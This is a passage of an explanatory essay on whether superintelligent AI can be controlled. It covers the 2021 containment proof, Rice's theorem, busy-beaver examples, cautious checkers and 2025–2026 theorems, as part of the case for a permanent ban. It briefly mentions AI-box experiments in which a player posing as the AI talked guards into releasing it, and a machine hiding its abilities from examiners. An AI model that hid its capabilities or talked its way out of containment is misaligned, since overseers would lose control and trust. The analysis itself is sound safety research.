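# Impossibility arguments about controlling superintelligent AI, and the case for a permanent ban

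## What it means to say that control is impossible

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every cognitive domain. Most people who work on its safety assume that, with enough effort, humans could learn to control it. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2022) complained that nobody has established this assumption. He and a minority of other researchers argue that it is false, and a few offer mathematical proofs. The dispute matters for policy because some proposals would halt the development of superintelligence until scientists can show that control works, and such a halt would be permanent if control is impossible.

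### Control, containment and alignment

Writers on the subject use the word "control" loosely. Yampolskiy collected more than thirty published definitions of the control problem and related problems, and they describe different things. Some concern what people can do to a machine, and others concern the machine's goals. A system can easily meet one kind of definition without meeting the other. A system locked in a sealed room might be under control and still have terrible goals, while one with excellent goals might resist being switched off.

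Control here means people's ability to keep a system's behaviour within limits they set and to correct or stop it. A system is aligned if its aims and behaviour match what people intend or value. Yampolskiy quotes an attempt by a researcher named Worley to define alignment formally. Let U_H and U_A be functions that score outcomes for a human H and an AI system A. Then A is aligned with H over a set of choices X if, for every x and y in X, U_H(x) ≤ U_H(y) implies U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y). That is, whenever the human rates y at least as highly as x, so does the AI system. Worley saw that this definition is difficult to apply to humanity as a whole, which may not have consistent preferences.

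Containment is narrower than control. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, count a machine as containable if some strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm to humans, and lets it act otherwise. Never switching the machine on would prevent harm, but it fails the second condition because it also blocks harmless actions.

In a 2014 book on superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided methods of control into capability control, which limits what the system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it tries to do. Alfonseca and colleagues summarise his scheme roughly as follows.

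| Class | Method | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Capability control | Boxing | Confining the system physically, or restricting its information, sensors and actuators |
| Capability control | Incentives | Making the system depend on a reward that people control |
| Capability control | Stunting | Running the system on inferior hardware or data |
| Capability control | Tripwires | Setting triggers that shut the system down if it becomes too dangerous |
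| Motivation selection | Direct specification | Programming in ethical rules, such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics |
| Motivation selection | Domesticity | Teaching the system to act within certain constraints |
| Motivation selection | Indirect normativity | Giving the system a procedure for selecting better moral rules |
| Motivation selection | Augmentation | Adding AI to something already benign, such as a human brain |

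Bostrom found weaknesses in all of these methods. A system working for a reward might doubt that its operators will provide it. A system told to maximise happiness might destroy life on Earth and run fast simulations of happy thoughts instead. Boxing a machine in total isolation makes it useless, but letting it talk to people gives it a chance to win them over. An experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, suggested that even a system limited to answering questions could manipulate its guards. Yampolskiy reports general agreement that capability control is a temporary measure at best, which would leave long-term control dependent on motivation selection.

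These are all reasons to think control difficult. To get from "difficult" to "impossible" some researchers turn to the theory of computation.

### What no algorithm can decide

An algorithm is a procedure that a person or machine can follow step by step without judgement. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing made the idea exact by describing an imaginary device, now known as a Turing machine. It has a tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol, and it is always in one of a finite number of states. At each step it reads the current square, and a fixed table of rules determines which symbol it writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. Turing also described a universal machine, which can imitate any other Turing machine if that machine's rules are written on its tape. A general-purpose computer is roughly a universal machine with limited memory.

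A Turing machine has an endless tape and unlimited time. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains, these assumptions make negative results very strong. If no Turing machine can compute something, no computer that anyone could build can either, provided the Turing machine is a fair model of computers. Positive results are weaker, because a computation that is possible on paper might need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can compute anything that any algorithm can.

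Here is a small program. It starts from a positive whole number n.

```
while n is greater than 1:
    if n is even, replace n with n / 2
    if n is odd, replace n with 3n + 1
stop
```

Started from 6, the Collatz procedure runs through 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and stops. Started from 27, it climbs as high as 9,232 and takes 111 steps to reach 1. The Collatz conjecture is that the procedure stops from every starting number, and nobody knows whether this is true. A computer-checked proof that Lech Mazur released in September 2026 on ProofAtlas, a site for formal mathematics, establishes that a positive fraction of starting numbers reach 1 quickly.

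The halting problem is to find an algorithm that takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly determines whether the program will eventually stop on that input. There is a short proof that no such algorithm exists.

Suppose somebody had written a perfect checker, H. A programmer could then write a second program, D, that takes the text of any program P and uses H to find out whether P halts when given its own text as input. D loops forever if H outputs "halts", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When D runs on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H outputs about it, so H is not a perfect checker.

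Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question undecidable when no algorithm gives the right answer in every case in finite time. The proof constructs, for each proposed checker, a program on which that checker fails. This is a worst-case result, which shows that every method fails on some program but leaves open how many programs a given method fails on. Alfonseca and colleagues note that undecidability does not rule out predicting whether particular programs halt. Engineers have built tools that prove termination for many real programs, including Windows device drivers, by allowing the tools to answer "unknown".

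In the early 1950s Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from halting to other properties of what a program does, as opposed to how its text is written. By Rice's theorem, if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. For example, suppose a programmer starts the small program from 27 and adds a final line that outputs "done". The longer program outputs "done" if and only if the original halts. The programmer can add that line to any program, after suppressing its other output, so a perfect checker for whether a program outputs "done" would also be a perfect checker for halting. The 2021 proof that containment cannot be computed replaces the output "done" with an act of harm.

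Alfonseca and colleagues state Rice's theorem for "any non-trivial property" of a Turing machine, which is too broad because the theorem covers only properties of a program's behaviour. Some programs contain loops and others don't, but a simple search of a program's text can determine whether it contains one. The distinction between text and behaviour matters here because a programmer can sometimes guarantee how a program behaves by restricting its text. In a simple language where loops are the only way to repeat an instruction, a program without loops always halts.

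### Three meanings of "impossible"

In *On Doing the Impossible*, Yudkowsky (2008) distinguished two meanings of "impossible." The word can refer to a mathematical proof from specified axioms, or it can mean "I can't see any way to do that." He admitted that all his own past uses had been of the second kind. He had once dismissed making an AI friendly to humans as impossible, and later took it up as merely extremely difficult.

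In the second usage, "impossible" means that the speaker knows of no solution. Yudkowsky contrasted this with gears, which people understand well enough to prove that no arrangement of them obeying known physics makes a perpetual motion machine. Someone confused about a field also finds no solutions, but can't tell how much work will remain once the confusion clears. Public-key encryption, which lets a sender reveal both the scrambled message and the method of scrambling without revealing the contents, would have looked hopeless to most people before its invention.

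That is a good reason for caution about the second usage, but it doesn't show that control is possible. Many things that nobody can see how to do really can't be done, and years of failure by able people are some evidence of impossibility. The weak point of the first usage is its axioms. A proof about idealised machines applies to real ones only if they satisfy its assumptions, so a critic may accept the proof and still reject the conclusion people draw from it.

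In a third sense, control is impossible only in the time available. Yampolskiy quotes an earlier passage in which Yudkowsky judged it more likely that the problem is solvable but that nobody will get round to solving it in time. If the obstacle is a shortage of time, a ban on development would provide that time and could end when the work is done. Only impossibility in the first sense guarantees that waiting will never help. In the second sense, nobody knows how long the wait would be, or whether it would end.

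### Three claims that sound alike

Discussions of undecidability and AI tend to run together three claims:

- No method can correctly judge, for every program, whether it is safe.
- No safe superintelligence exists among all the programs that anyone could write.
- People cannot build a superintelligence that they know to be safe.

The halting problem and Rice's theorem support the first claim if safety is defined precisely enough for a theorem to apply. The other two claims do not follow from the first.

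Anyone who proves that the safety of superintelligent programs is undecidable has also proved, on the same definitions, that some of them are safe. A question is undecidable over a class of programs only if both answers occur within the class. If every superintelligent program were unsafe, a checker that always answered "unsafe" would be right every time. A proof that covers programs in general leaves open whether any superintelligent program is safe, because the safe programs might all be weak, like the one that plays noughts and crosses, Yampolskiy's own example of a fully controllable AI.

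Knowing that a particular system is safe is a different task from judging every system, because a builder can choose what to build. Suppose a programmer needs a version of the small program above that certainly halts. The programmer can add a counter that stops the run after a thousand steps, without settling the Collatz conjecture. Anyone can check that the new version halts from every starting number, although the counter will stop some runs before they reach 1. No theorem about arbitrary programs rules out this guarantee.

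Turing and Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it is provable, but mathematicians have continued to prove particular statements. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Golden (2026) reported in *Man claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* that the proof is contained within 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

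None of this shows that people *can* build a superintelligence they know to be safe. Adding a step counter to a program is trivial, but nobody has an equivalent for a machine that outthinks its makers. Developers also train today's leading systems rather than writing them line by line, and then have to judge whatever the training produced, which is closer to receiving an arbitrary program from a stranger. Alfonseca and colleagues add that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a superintelligence useful against epidemics or poverty could not be so restricted. That may be right, but it is a premise about engineering and needs its own evidence.

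### The argument in steps

The case for a ban that never lifts can now be set out in four steps.

1. Control of a superintelligent system is impossible.
2. A superintelligent system that nobody controls risks catastrophe.
3. Governments should therefore ban its development until somebody achieves control.
4. Nobody ever will, so the ban never ends.

A conditional moratorium is a halt that ends once a stated exit condition is met, whereas a permanent ban has no exit condition. The halt described in step 3 is a conditional moratorium. According to step 4, it would be permanent in effect because its exit condition can never be met. Some proposals cover frontier development as well as superintelligence. Frontier development means training general-purpose AI systems more capable than existing ones.

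Most of the theoretical dispute is about step 1. The 2021 containment proof bears on it, as do theorems from 2025 and 2026 about finite machines and small error rates, and Yampolskiy's broader argument that advanced AI cannot be controlled. The main technical reply is that engineers could design systems from the start to make proofs about them possible, much as the programmer adds a counter. The rest of the argument works only if step 1 means at least that people can never build a superintelligence they know they can control. It is not enough that no method can judge every program.

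Step 2 does not follow from step 1, because an uncontrolled system with good aims might do no harm. But step 2 is only a claim about risk, and the risk is hard to dismiss if nobody can confirm the system's aims beforehand. Arguments that one safe system would not be enough are relevant to both steps, since a single controlled system gives little protection against others that nobody controls.

Step 3 is a policy judgement that depends on both the danger and what people would give up by forgoing the technology. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, a draft treaty and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026 are three attempts to set terms for a halt, and their wording also affects step 4. A ban that lifts when experts broadly agree that the danger is manageable could end even if control can't be strictly proved. A ban with an exit condition that can't be met might still collapse,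 or a later government might repeal it. Step 4 therefore also depends on practical evidence, including the record of three earlier moratoria and the dispute over whether an indefinite pause could hold and whether its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks.

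## The 2021 proof that containment cannot be computed

In January 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues published a proof that no algorithm can contain every superintelligent machine, and newspapers covered it widely. The Max Planck Society announced the result in a press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, as showing that a superintelligent AI would be "fundamentally impossible to control". The theorem is correct, but it is much narrower than that claim.

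### From halting to harm

The proof concerns a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world according to its output. Alfonseca and colleagues divide containment into two functions.

```
Harm(R, D):
    if running R on D would harm humans, return TRUE
    otherwise, return FALSE

Control(R, D):
    if Harm(R, D) is TRUE, stop R from running on D
    otherwise, let R run on D
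```

The harming problem is to write a version of Harm that gives the right answer for every R and every D. The containment problem is to do the same for Control. Since Harm must not hurt anybody while it works, the authors conclude that it has to simulate R in isolation from the world. This conclusion seems too strong, because a checker might instead analyze the text of R without running it. But the proof doesn't depend on this point and rules out perfect checkers of both kinds.

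The proof adds an act of harm to the end of an arbitrary computation. Let T be any Turing machine, I any input to T, and HarmHumans() an explicit instruction that harms people and finishes in finite time.

```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I
    HarmHumans()
```

A Turing machine has no contact with the outside world, so running T harms nobody. HaltHarm therefore harms people if and only if T halts on I. If a working version of Harm existed, applying it to HaltHarm with input (T, I) would determine whether T halts on I. The answer TRUE would mean that T halts, and FALSE would mean that it runs forever. That would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do, so no working version of Harm exists. The harming problem is therefore undecidable, which is the paper's Theorem 1.

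A working version of Control is impossible for the same reason. Control would permit a run exactly when the run is harmless, so anyone who had it could get Harm's answers by checking which runs it permitted.

The argument uses one fixed program, HaltHarm, and varies only its input. For some individual programs, including HaltHarm, no algorithm can determine which inputs lead to harm. This weakens the reply that engineers need to check only the one program they have built.

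### From HaltHarm to superintelligence

HaltHarm is a two-line program with no intelligence, so Alfonseca and colleagues add Assumption 2 to extend Theorem 1 to superintelligence. They assume that R can simulate a universal Turing machine, that D includes every input such a machine could take, and that the language of R contains the instruction HarmHumans(). They defend this by arguing that both the program and the world are arbitrarily complex, and they quote Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. From Assumption 2 they derive Corollary 3, that the containment problem is incomputable.

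Assumption 2 is easy to satisfy. HaltHarm satisfies it, and so would an ordinary phone with unlimited memory and some way of hurting people. Alfonseca and colleagues more or less accept this. They write that nobody can prove that opening an app won't start a chain of events that ends in the transmission of missile launch codes, yet people have good reason to feel safe using their phones every day. They doubt that the same "practical safety" would extend to a superintelligence, because machine learning makes behaviour harder to foresee, but they say that this question cannot be answered using computability theory. The reason to worry about superintelligence in particular therefore comes from outside the proof.

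The corollary also holds only for the whole class of programs that satisfy Assumption 2, not for each program in it. A program could simulate any Turing machine on request, print the result, and contain no call to HarmHumans(). It would satisfy the assumption because it can simulate a universal machine and its language includes the harmful instruction. Yet it would be harmless on every input, and anyone who read its code could see why. The ability to run any computation therefore does not make a program's conduct undecidable. For HaltHarm, harm is undecidable because it depends on the outcome of whatever computation the program receives.

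### Recognising a superintelligence

Alfonseca and colleagues also claim that "we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived." They treat displaying superintelligence as a property that Rice's theorem covers, and conclude that no algorithm can decide which programs have it.

Rice's theorem applies only to properties that depend entirely on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), the physicist Fox argues that intelligence is probably not such a property. He imagines a ChatGPT that takes a year to reply to each query. Its answers might match the fast version's word for word, but people would consider it less intelligent. If intelligence depends partly on speed, Rice's theorem does not apply to it. Fox offers this as a conjecture and leaves open whether intelligence is decidable, since he also proves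 that some properties the theorem does not cover are undecidable.

Examiners could find out whether a machine outperforms everybody by giving it a long list of hard tasks with deadlines and comparing its results with those of the best human experts. They wouldn't need an algorithm that classifies all possible programs. A machine that hid its abilities might fool them, but Rice's theorem has no bearing on that kind of deception.

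Fox also disputes the result about containment, less successfully. He agrees that containment is undecidable if it means only that a machine never produces a harmful output. He prefers a stricter definition, under which the machine also must not leak dangerous information while it computes. For example, a machine that writes a secret on its tape and then erases it has leaked the secret to anyone watching the tape. Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether containment is decidable under that definition, but Theorem 1 doesn't rely on Rice's theorem. Its proof reduces the halting problem directly to the harming problem. Fox suspects that containment is undecidable even under his own definition. He cites experiments in which Yudkowsky played the AI and talked his way out in three of five trials. Those trials are evidence that human guards are fallible, but they don't bear on decidability.

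### What the proof assumes

Theorem 1 excludes a perfect checker under five conditions:

- The checker must handle every program and every input.
- It must always reach an answer.
- It must never err, either by clearing a harmful run or by blocking a harmless one.
- The machine under examination has unlimited memory.
- Harm is a well-defined operation.

The requirement to handle every program is the easiest to drop, because an operator can refuse to run anything outside a class of programs that engineers know how to analyse. For instance, if HaltHarm had to abandon T after a thousand steps and exit, a checker could simulate those steps and see whether the harmful instruction came next.

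A remark by co-author Iyad Rahwan in the Max Planck Society's press release depends on the requirement that a containment algorithm always give an answer. He warned that people watching the algorithm could not tell whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain it, which would make it unusable. Suppose a checker simulates a program with HarmHumans() disabled to see whether the program reaches that instruction. A harmful program reaches it after finitely many steps, so the checker eventually detects every harmful program if it is left running. It runs forever only if the program is harmless. But however long it has been running, nobody knows whether the harmful instruction is still to come. This makes the checker slow but not unsafe, provided that the real machine stays off in the meantime.

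No physical computer has unlimited memory. A program with finite memory must eventually stop or return to an earlier configuration, so whether it halts can be decided in principle, though this may take an absurdly long time. Theorems from 2025 and 2026 address whether this offers a practical way around the 2021 proof.

The proof treats harm as a well-defined operation, which favours those who think containment is possible. Fox quotes the philosopher Derek Leben, who asks whether it harms people to insult them, lie to them or trespass on their property. A real checker would need answers to such questions before it could start. But the assumption also makes HaltHarm a strange model of danger. If harm is a single labelled instruction, a guard can let the program run and intercept that instruction when it comes up, without predicting anything or interrupting harmless runs. Real actions aren't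 labelled as harmful or harmless. Opening a valve can be routine or disastrous depending on what is in the pipe, so a guard who watches actions still has to foresee their effects. This is hard because the world is complicated, and it would remain hard even if someone could solve the halting problem.

### The busy-beaver illustration

Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, to illustrate how difficult containment would be in practice. Among all the Turing machines with n states and two symbols that eventually halt when started on a blank tape, the busy beaver is the one that leaves the most non-blank symbols. No algorithm can find it for every n. In 2021 mathematicians knew the answer only up to four states, and no one had managed to prove that about 40 of the five-state machines run forever. If mathematicians could not analyze such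 small machines, they reasoned, judging whether a superintelligence will do harm must be even harder.

Mathematicians have since settled the five-state case. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes a proof, completed in 2024 and checked with the proof assistant Coq, that no five-state machine halts after more than 47,176,870 steps. The proof establishes whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. Most of the contributors had no academic affiliation. In 1990 Allen Brady, who had solved the four-state case, predicted that nobody would ever prove this result.

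The busy beaver is therefore a less discouraging example than it was. No universal method exists, so the collaborators wrote many partial ones, each of which handles a large family of machines, and wrote individual proofs for the remaining 13 machines. Alfonseca and colleagues drew much the same lesson from Radó's work, that the problem may be solvable for any given n, but the method has to grow more complex without limit as n increases. The six-state value may be out of reach for a long time. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists it as unsolved and explains that finding it requires solving a problem similar to the Collatz conjecture, which arises from a six-state machine called Antihydra.

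Size is often not what makes a machine hard to analyse, although the comparison with superintelligence relies on the assumption that it is. A machine with a million states that passes through each of them once and stops is easy to analyse, while Antihydra is hard to analyse with only six. Blanchard and colleagues compare the 13 difficult machines to deep-sea life because no human engineered them and people found them only by exploring. In this respect, a system that emerges from training is more like these machines than like a device driver. This seems a better reason for pessimism than the number of states.

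### A checker that refuses by default

The remaining condition is that the checker must never clear a harmful run or block a harmless one. A checker that never clears a harmful run is easy to write if people accept that it will block some harmless ones.

```
Cautious(R, D):
    simulate R on D for up to a billion steps, with HarmHumans() disabled
    if R stops without reaching HarmHumans(), allow the run
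    if somebody has supplied a valid proof that R never reaches
        HarmHumans() on D, allow the run
    otherwise, block the run
```

Cautious always gives an answer, because running a billion steps and checking a proof both take a finite amount of time. It never clears a harmful run. Theorem 1 does not rule it out, because it does make mistakes, all of them unnecessary refusals.

Skelet #1, one of the 13 difficult five-state machines, is an example of a harmless program that leads to a refusal. It never halts, so a program that runs Skelet #1 and then calls HarmHumans() never reaches the call. Skelet #1 behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps before it settles into an endless loop. A computer that simulated 10^18 steps a second would need about 1.7 × 10^26 years to reach the loop. Cautious stops after a billion steps and blocks the program, unless it is given the proof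 that Skelet #1 never halts.

| What runs before HarmHumans() | Is the program harmful? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Collatz procedure, started from 27 | Yes, because it stops after 111 steps | Blocked |
| Skelet #1, with no proof supplied | No, because it never halts | Blocked |
| Skelet #1, with its proof supplied | No | Allowed |
| A 25-state machine that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false | No, if the conjecture is true | Blocked until somebody supplies a proof |

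The last row shows how a program that is blocked now could later be cleared. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The machine, which Blanchard and colleagues mention, tests the even numbers in order and halts if it finds an exception. Cautious blocks the program until someone supplies a proof of the conjecture.

A cautious checker, one that always answers and never clears a harmful run, must block infinitely many harmless runs. If it blocked only finitely many, writing those exceptions into it would produce a perfect checker, and Theorem 1 shows that no perfect checker exists. More proofs and more time reduce needless refusals but can never make their number finite.

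How much this matters depends on which runs they are, and the theorem doesn't establish that. They might all be curiosities like Skelet #1, or they might include every superintelligence worth having. At the extreme, a checker that blocks everything is perfectly safe and amounts to a permanent ban. But the proof doesn't rule out that a checker like Cautious could clear a superintelligent program, which would give its operators the assurance they wanted about that program.

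In a 2016 draft, Alfonseca and colleagues argued that containment is impossible. The published version says only that "total containment" is impossible, and it adds a paragraph on approximate solutions of the kind programmers already use to verify source code. They now concede that, in the best case, people would have to live with an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful. Needless refusals count as errors too, and a cautious checker makes only errors of that kind, so a positive error rate doesn't mean that some chance of catastrophe must always remain.

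### Arbitrary programs and designed ones

Alfonseca and colleagues foresaw the objection that engineers could restrict themselves to programs they know how to verify. They reply that a useful superintelligence would be written in a Turing-complete language, meaning one that can express any algorithm, and would have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. The point about languages is weak, since engineers also write device drivers in Turing-complete languages and still prove that many of them terminate. Powerful sensors and open-ended input are a more serious obstacle, because a verifier would have to cover situations nobody has thought of.

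A month after the proof appeared, researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge published a rebuttal, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It traces the core of the argument to Rice's work in 1953 and argues that the proof wrongly applies a result about arbitrary programs to particular ones. The problems people want an AI to solve are not arbitrary, it argues, so engineers could build the AI not to run arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, yet people choose what to compute for reasons, and their conduct is not unpredictable in principle. CSER concedes that people are hard to predict in practice, and that complex AI systems may have unintended consequences that are "a great potential source of risk". The rebuttal argues that verifying an advanced system is possible, but it offers no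 method.

Even Yampolskiy, the leading advocate of the view that superintelligent AI cannot be controlled, accepts the criticism in theory. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he writes that the proof succeeds "but only for arbitrary programs". He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who put the chances of controlling a superintelligent machine from outer space at roughly zero, but added that this is fortunately not the task, because people will design the machine themselves.

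Yampolskiy doubts that whoever builds the first general AI will design it with safety in mind. He notes that a leading machine-learning conference might attract 10,000 people and its safety workshop 100, so perhaps about 1% of researchers work on safety. If each of them were ten times as productive as other researchers, there would be at most a 9% chance that the first general AI came from a group that had designed it for safety from the start, and at least a 91% chance that it was "an arbitrary AI".

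Conference attendance is a crude basis for such a figure, and Yampolskiy uses "arbitrary" in a different sense from Theorem 1. In the theorem, the word covers every possible program, including those designed to defeat the checker. Yampolskiy uses it for a program whose makers gave little thought to safety. Such a program may well be very hard to verify, but Theorem 1 is not evidence of that. His estimate is about developers' priorities, which governments and companies can change. If it is right, it supports a halt until developers change how they build these systems, which they could do.

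## Theorems of 2025 and 2026 on finite machines and small error rates

The 2021 proof assumes a machine with unlimited memory and rules out only a checker that never makes a mistake. Critics can object that real computers are finite and that nobody needs perfect safety. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 try to answer these objections. In the most informative, *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines an AI assistant that writes small programs and a gatekeeper that must decide from the code alone whether each may run.

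### Confirming violations and confirming compliance

Pérez-Acle considers three rules separately. The first is that a program must never perform a forbidden operation, which he calls opening the safe. The second concerns confidentiality and requires a program to publish the same report whichever of two secret memos it receives. The third requires a program to answer every request eventually.

For each rule, he asks what finite evidence can establish. Evidence here means a certificate that a mechanical procedure can check in finite time. If a program opens the safe after 500 steps, the number 500 is a certificate of the violation, because anyone can run the program for 500 steps and see the violation.

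| Rule | Does every violation have a certificate? | Does every compliant program have one? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report for either memo | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

The first rule is lopsided because a program that opens the safe does so at a definite step, while one that has run for a million steps without opening it may still open it at the next. Some compliant programs have certificates, such as a proof that the program can't reach the forbidden operation. To show that no system of certificates covers all of them, Pérez-Acle reuses the 2021 reduction, in which a program runs an arbitrary computation and then performs the forbidden operation. Such a program is compliant exactly when the computation never halts. If every compliant program had a certificate, anyone could solve the halting problem by running the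 computation and searching for a certificate at the same time, since eventually either the computation would halt or the search would find a certificate.

Neither a breach of confidentiality nor compliance with it can always be confirmed, because a report can be late. Suppose a program publishes a single 0 when it receives the first memo, but when it receives the second, it runs an arbitrary computation and publishes the 0 only if that computation halts. If the computation never halts, the second report stays blank and the program has leaked which memo it received. An observer sees only that the 0 hasn't arrived yet, so confirming the leak would mean confirming that the computation never halts. Confirming compliance is no easier, because a program that runs an arbitrary computation and then publishes the memo itself is compliant exactly when the computation never halts.

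The third rule fails in much the same way. A program that answers only after an arbitrary computation halts breaks the rule if and only if the computation runs forever. Pérez-Acle uses a different program to rule out certificates of compliance. It handles request number n by running the computation for n steps, then answers if the computation is still going and doesn't answer if it has halted. It therefore answers every request if and only if the computation never halts.

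His practical lesson for people who write rules is that evidence can confirm compliance if the rule demands a visible act, such as publishing a signed statement before doing anything else. That is true, but a program can sign the statement and then open the safe, so such rules can't replace the prohibitions that people care about most.

Pérez-Acle's example of a program that nobody can currently clear also depends on Goldbach's conjecture. The program searches for a counterexample and opens the safe if it finds one. Nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10^18. He ran the program for up to a million steps, and it did nothing forbidden. As a control, he ran a similar program that looks for a square number of at least one million, and it opened the safe at step 1,001.

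A proof of the conjecture would show that the Goldbach program is safe, but there will always be another program that nobody has proved safe. For any sound rulebook, meaning one that never certifies an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program that the rulebook doesn't certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. A sound rulebook can't contain that certificate, so the program searches forever and does no harm. Its code is only slightly longer than the code that checks the rulebook's certificates. People who trust the rulebook can follow this argument and add the program to it by hand. The longer rulebook is also sound, so the same construction gives another safe program that it doesn't certify.

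### What a time limit costs

If programs may run for at most T steps, the gatekeeper can decide whether a program opens the safe within that limit by running it in a sealed environment for T steps. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. His proof uses a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

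```
Contrary(T):
    run the checker on the code of Contrary, with time limit T
    if the verdict is "allow", open the safe
    if the verdict is "refuse", stop
```

A standard theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. Suppose the limit is an hour and the checker takes a minute. Contrary then has the verdict in time to act on it. If the verdict is "allow", Contrary opens the safe, and the checker has cleared a dangerous program. If the verdict is "refuse", Contrary stops, and the checker has blocked a harmless one. The checker can avoid both errors only by taking so long that Contrary reaches the limit before it can act, in which case "allow" is correct. An always-correct checker must therefore spend about T steps on Contrary, up to a constant factor that depends on how efficiently one program can run another.

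Pérez-Acle also tested this by running eight checkers on programs written to contradict them, at eight time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran each program for the whole limit was right every time. The other seven were wrong every time, including one that ran the program for half the limit and one that flipped a coin.

The theorem covers only checkers that make no errors of either kind. The cautious checker described earlier, which blocks anything it can't clear, would block Contrary after a brief inspection. That would be an error, but it would only prevent people from using a program that does nothing.

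### Finite memory

A program with m bits of memory has at most 2^m configurations. If it runs for 2^m steps without opening the safe, it has repeated a configuration and will repeat the same loop forever. The safety of a finite program is therefore decidable in principle, but not necessarily in practice. A program with 266 bits of memory, enough to store about 33 letters, can have more configurations than there are atoms in the observable universe.

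Pérez-Acle says that there is no general shortcut, and that a checker which is always right about m-bit programs needs on the order of 2^m steps. His proof doesn't quite establish this. He does prove that such a checker needs roughly m bits of memory or more, so it can't be much smaller than the programs it checks. But Contrary, the program that forces the checker to take 2^m steps, has to run the checker inside itself, so it needs at least as much memory as the checker. It is therefore too large to be one of the m-bit programs.

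Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that checking a single finite system is PSPACE-hard in the worst case, which means at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Most computer scientists believe that some of those problems have no fast solution. This conjecture, written P ≠ PSPACE, is the usual reason to expect no shortcut. If it is true, no fast method checks every finite system correctly, though many individual systems may still be easy to check.

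Undecidability returns in Gumbau Mezquita's paper only when a checker must certify a property across every possible finite configuration. He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide which statements of first-order logic hold in all finite structures. He argues that certifying the one machine a builder has may not be enough, because an AI system able to rewrite itself might become a different machine.

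He models self-modification as a fixed rule that turns each program into its successor, and proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the successor has the same safety status. The theorem assumes that the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe. He also counts a program that never produces output as unsafe, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover prohibitions, which a silent program obeys, though a similar proof would cover them.

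The more serious problem is that his own example contradicts his conclusion that nobody can predict whether a system *already known to be safe* will stay safe. In the example, a program counts as safe if it gives an output for every input, and the modification rule removes every output except one. The successor is therefore never safe, which anyone can predict without calculation. Only the safety of the original program is undecidable.

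Some rules support Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion, such as one under which the successor does harm exactly when a computation inside the present version halts. But developers might be able to choose a rule that permits only harmless changes. He accepts that the theorem doesn't apply if developers restrict a system to suitable modifications, though this would somewhat limit its ability to improve. The theorem doesn't establish whether people could hold a superintelligence to such a restriction, which is itself a question about control. He also writes that his results don't imply that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe. His argument about AI systems that supervise other AI systems is similar and depends on similar conditions.

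### How often random programs are hard to judge

None of these theorems shows how common the hard cases are. To get some idea, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. They ran on a simple simulated machine that could store numbers, add and subtract 1, jump to another instruction, publish a value or open the safe. He ran each program for a fixed number of steps and allowed it if nothing forbidden had happened. He compared these verdicts with the correct answers, determined from separate evidence such as the program halting or repeating a configuration.

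About 1.6% of the programs were unsafe. Among unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step test wrongly allowed 30.2%, a 16-step test 2.9%, and a 32-step test 0.2%. Across programs of all lengths, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. Unsafe programs typically opened the safe within the first six steps, and the slowest took 123.

For confidentiality, however, the test wrongly refused a small share of the compliant programs no matter how long it ran, between 0.03% and 0.37% depending on the programs' length. Pérez-Acle traced these errors to programs that publish the same endless sequence at different speeds for the two memos. Whenever the test stops, one report is longer than the other, so they look different. A more lenient test could compare the reports only up to the length of the shorter one, but it would wrongly accept a program whose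 second report stops for good.

Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". This seems right for the programs he generated, although he left out those whose status he couldn't establish, and the hardest cases may be among them. A random string of 24 instructions is also a poor model of an AI system, because training doesn't produce programs at random, though it doesn't normally produce ones designed to defeat a particular checker either. He acknowledges that the simulations don't estimate how deployed agents behave.

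### What a checker can still guarantee

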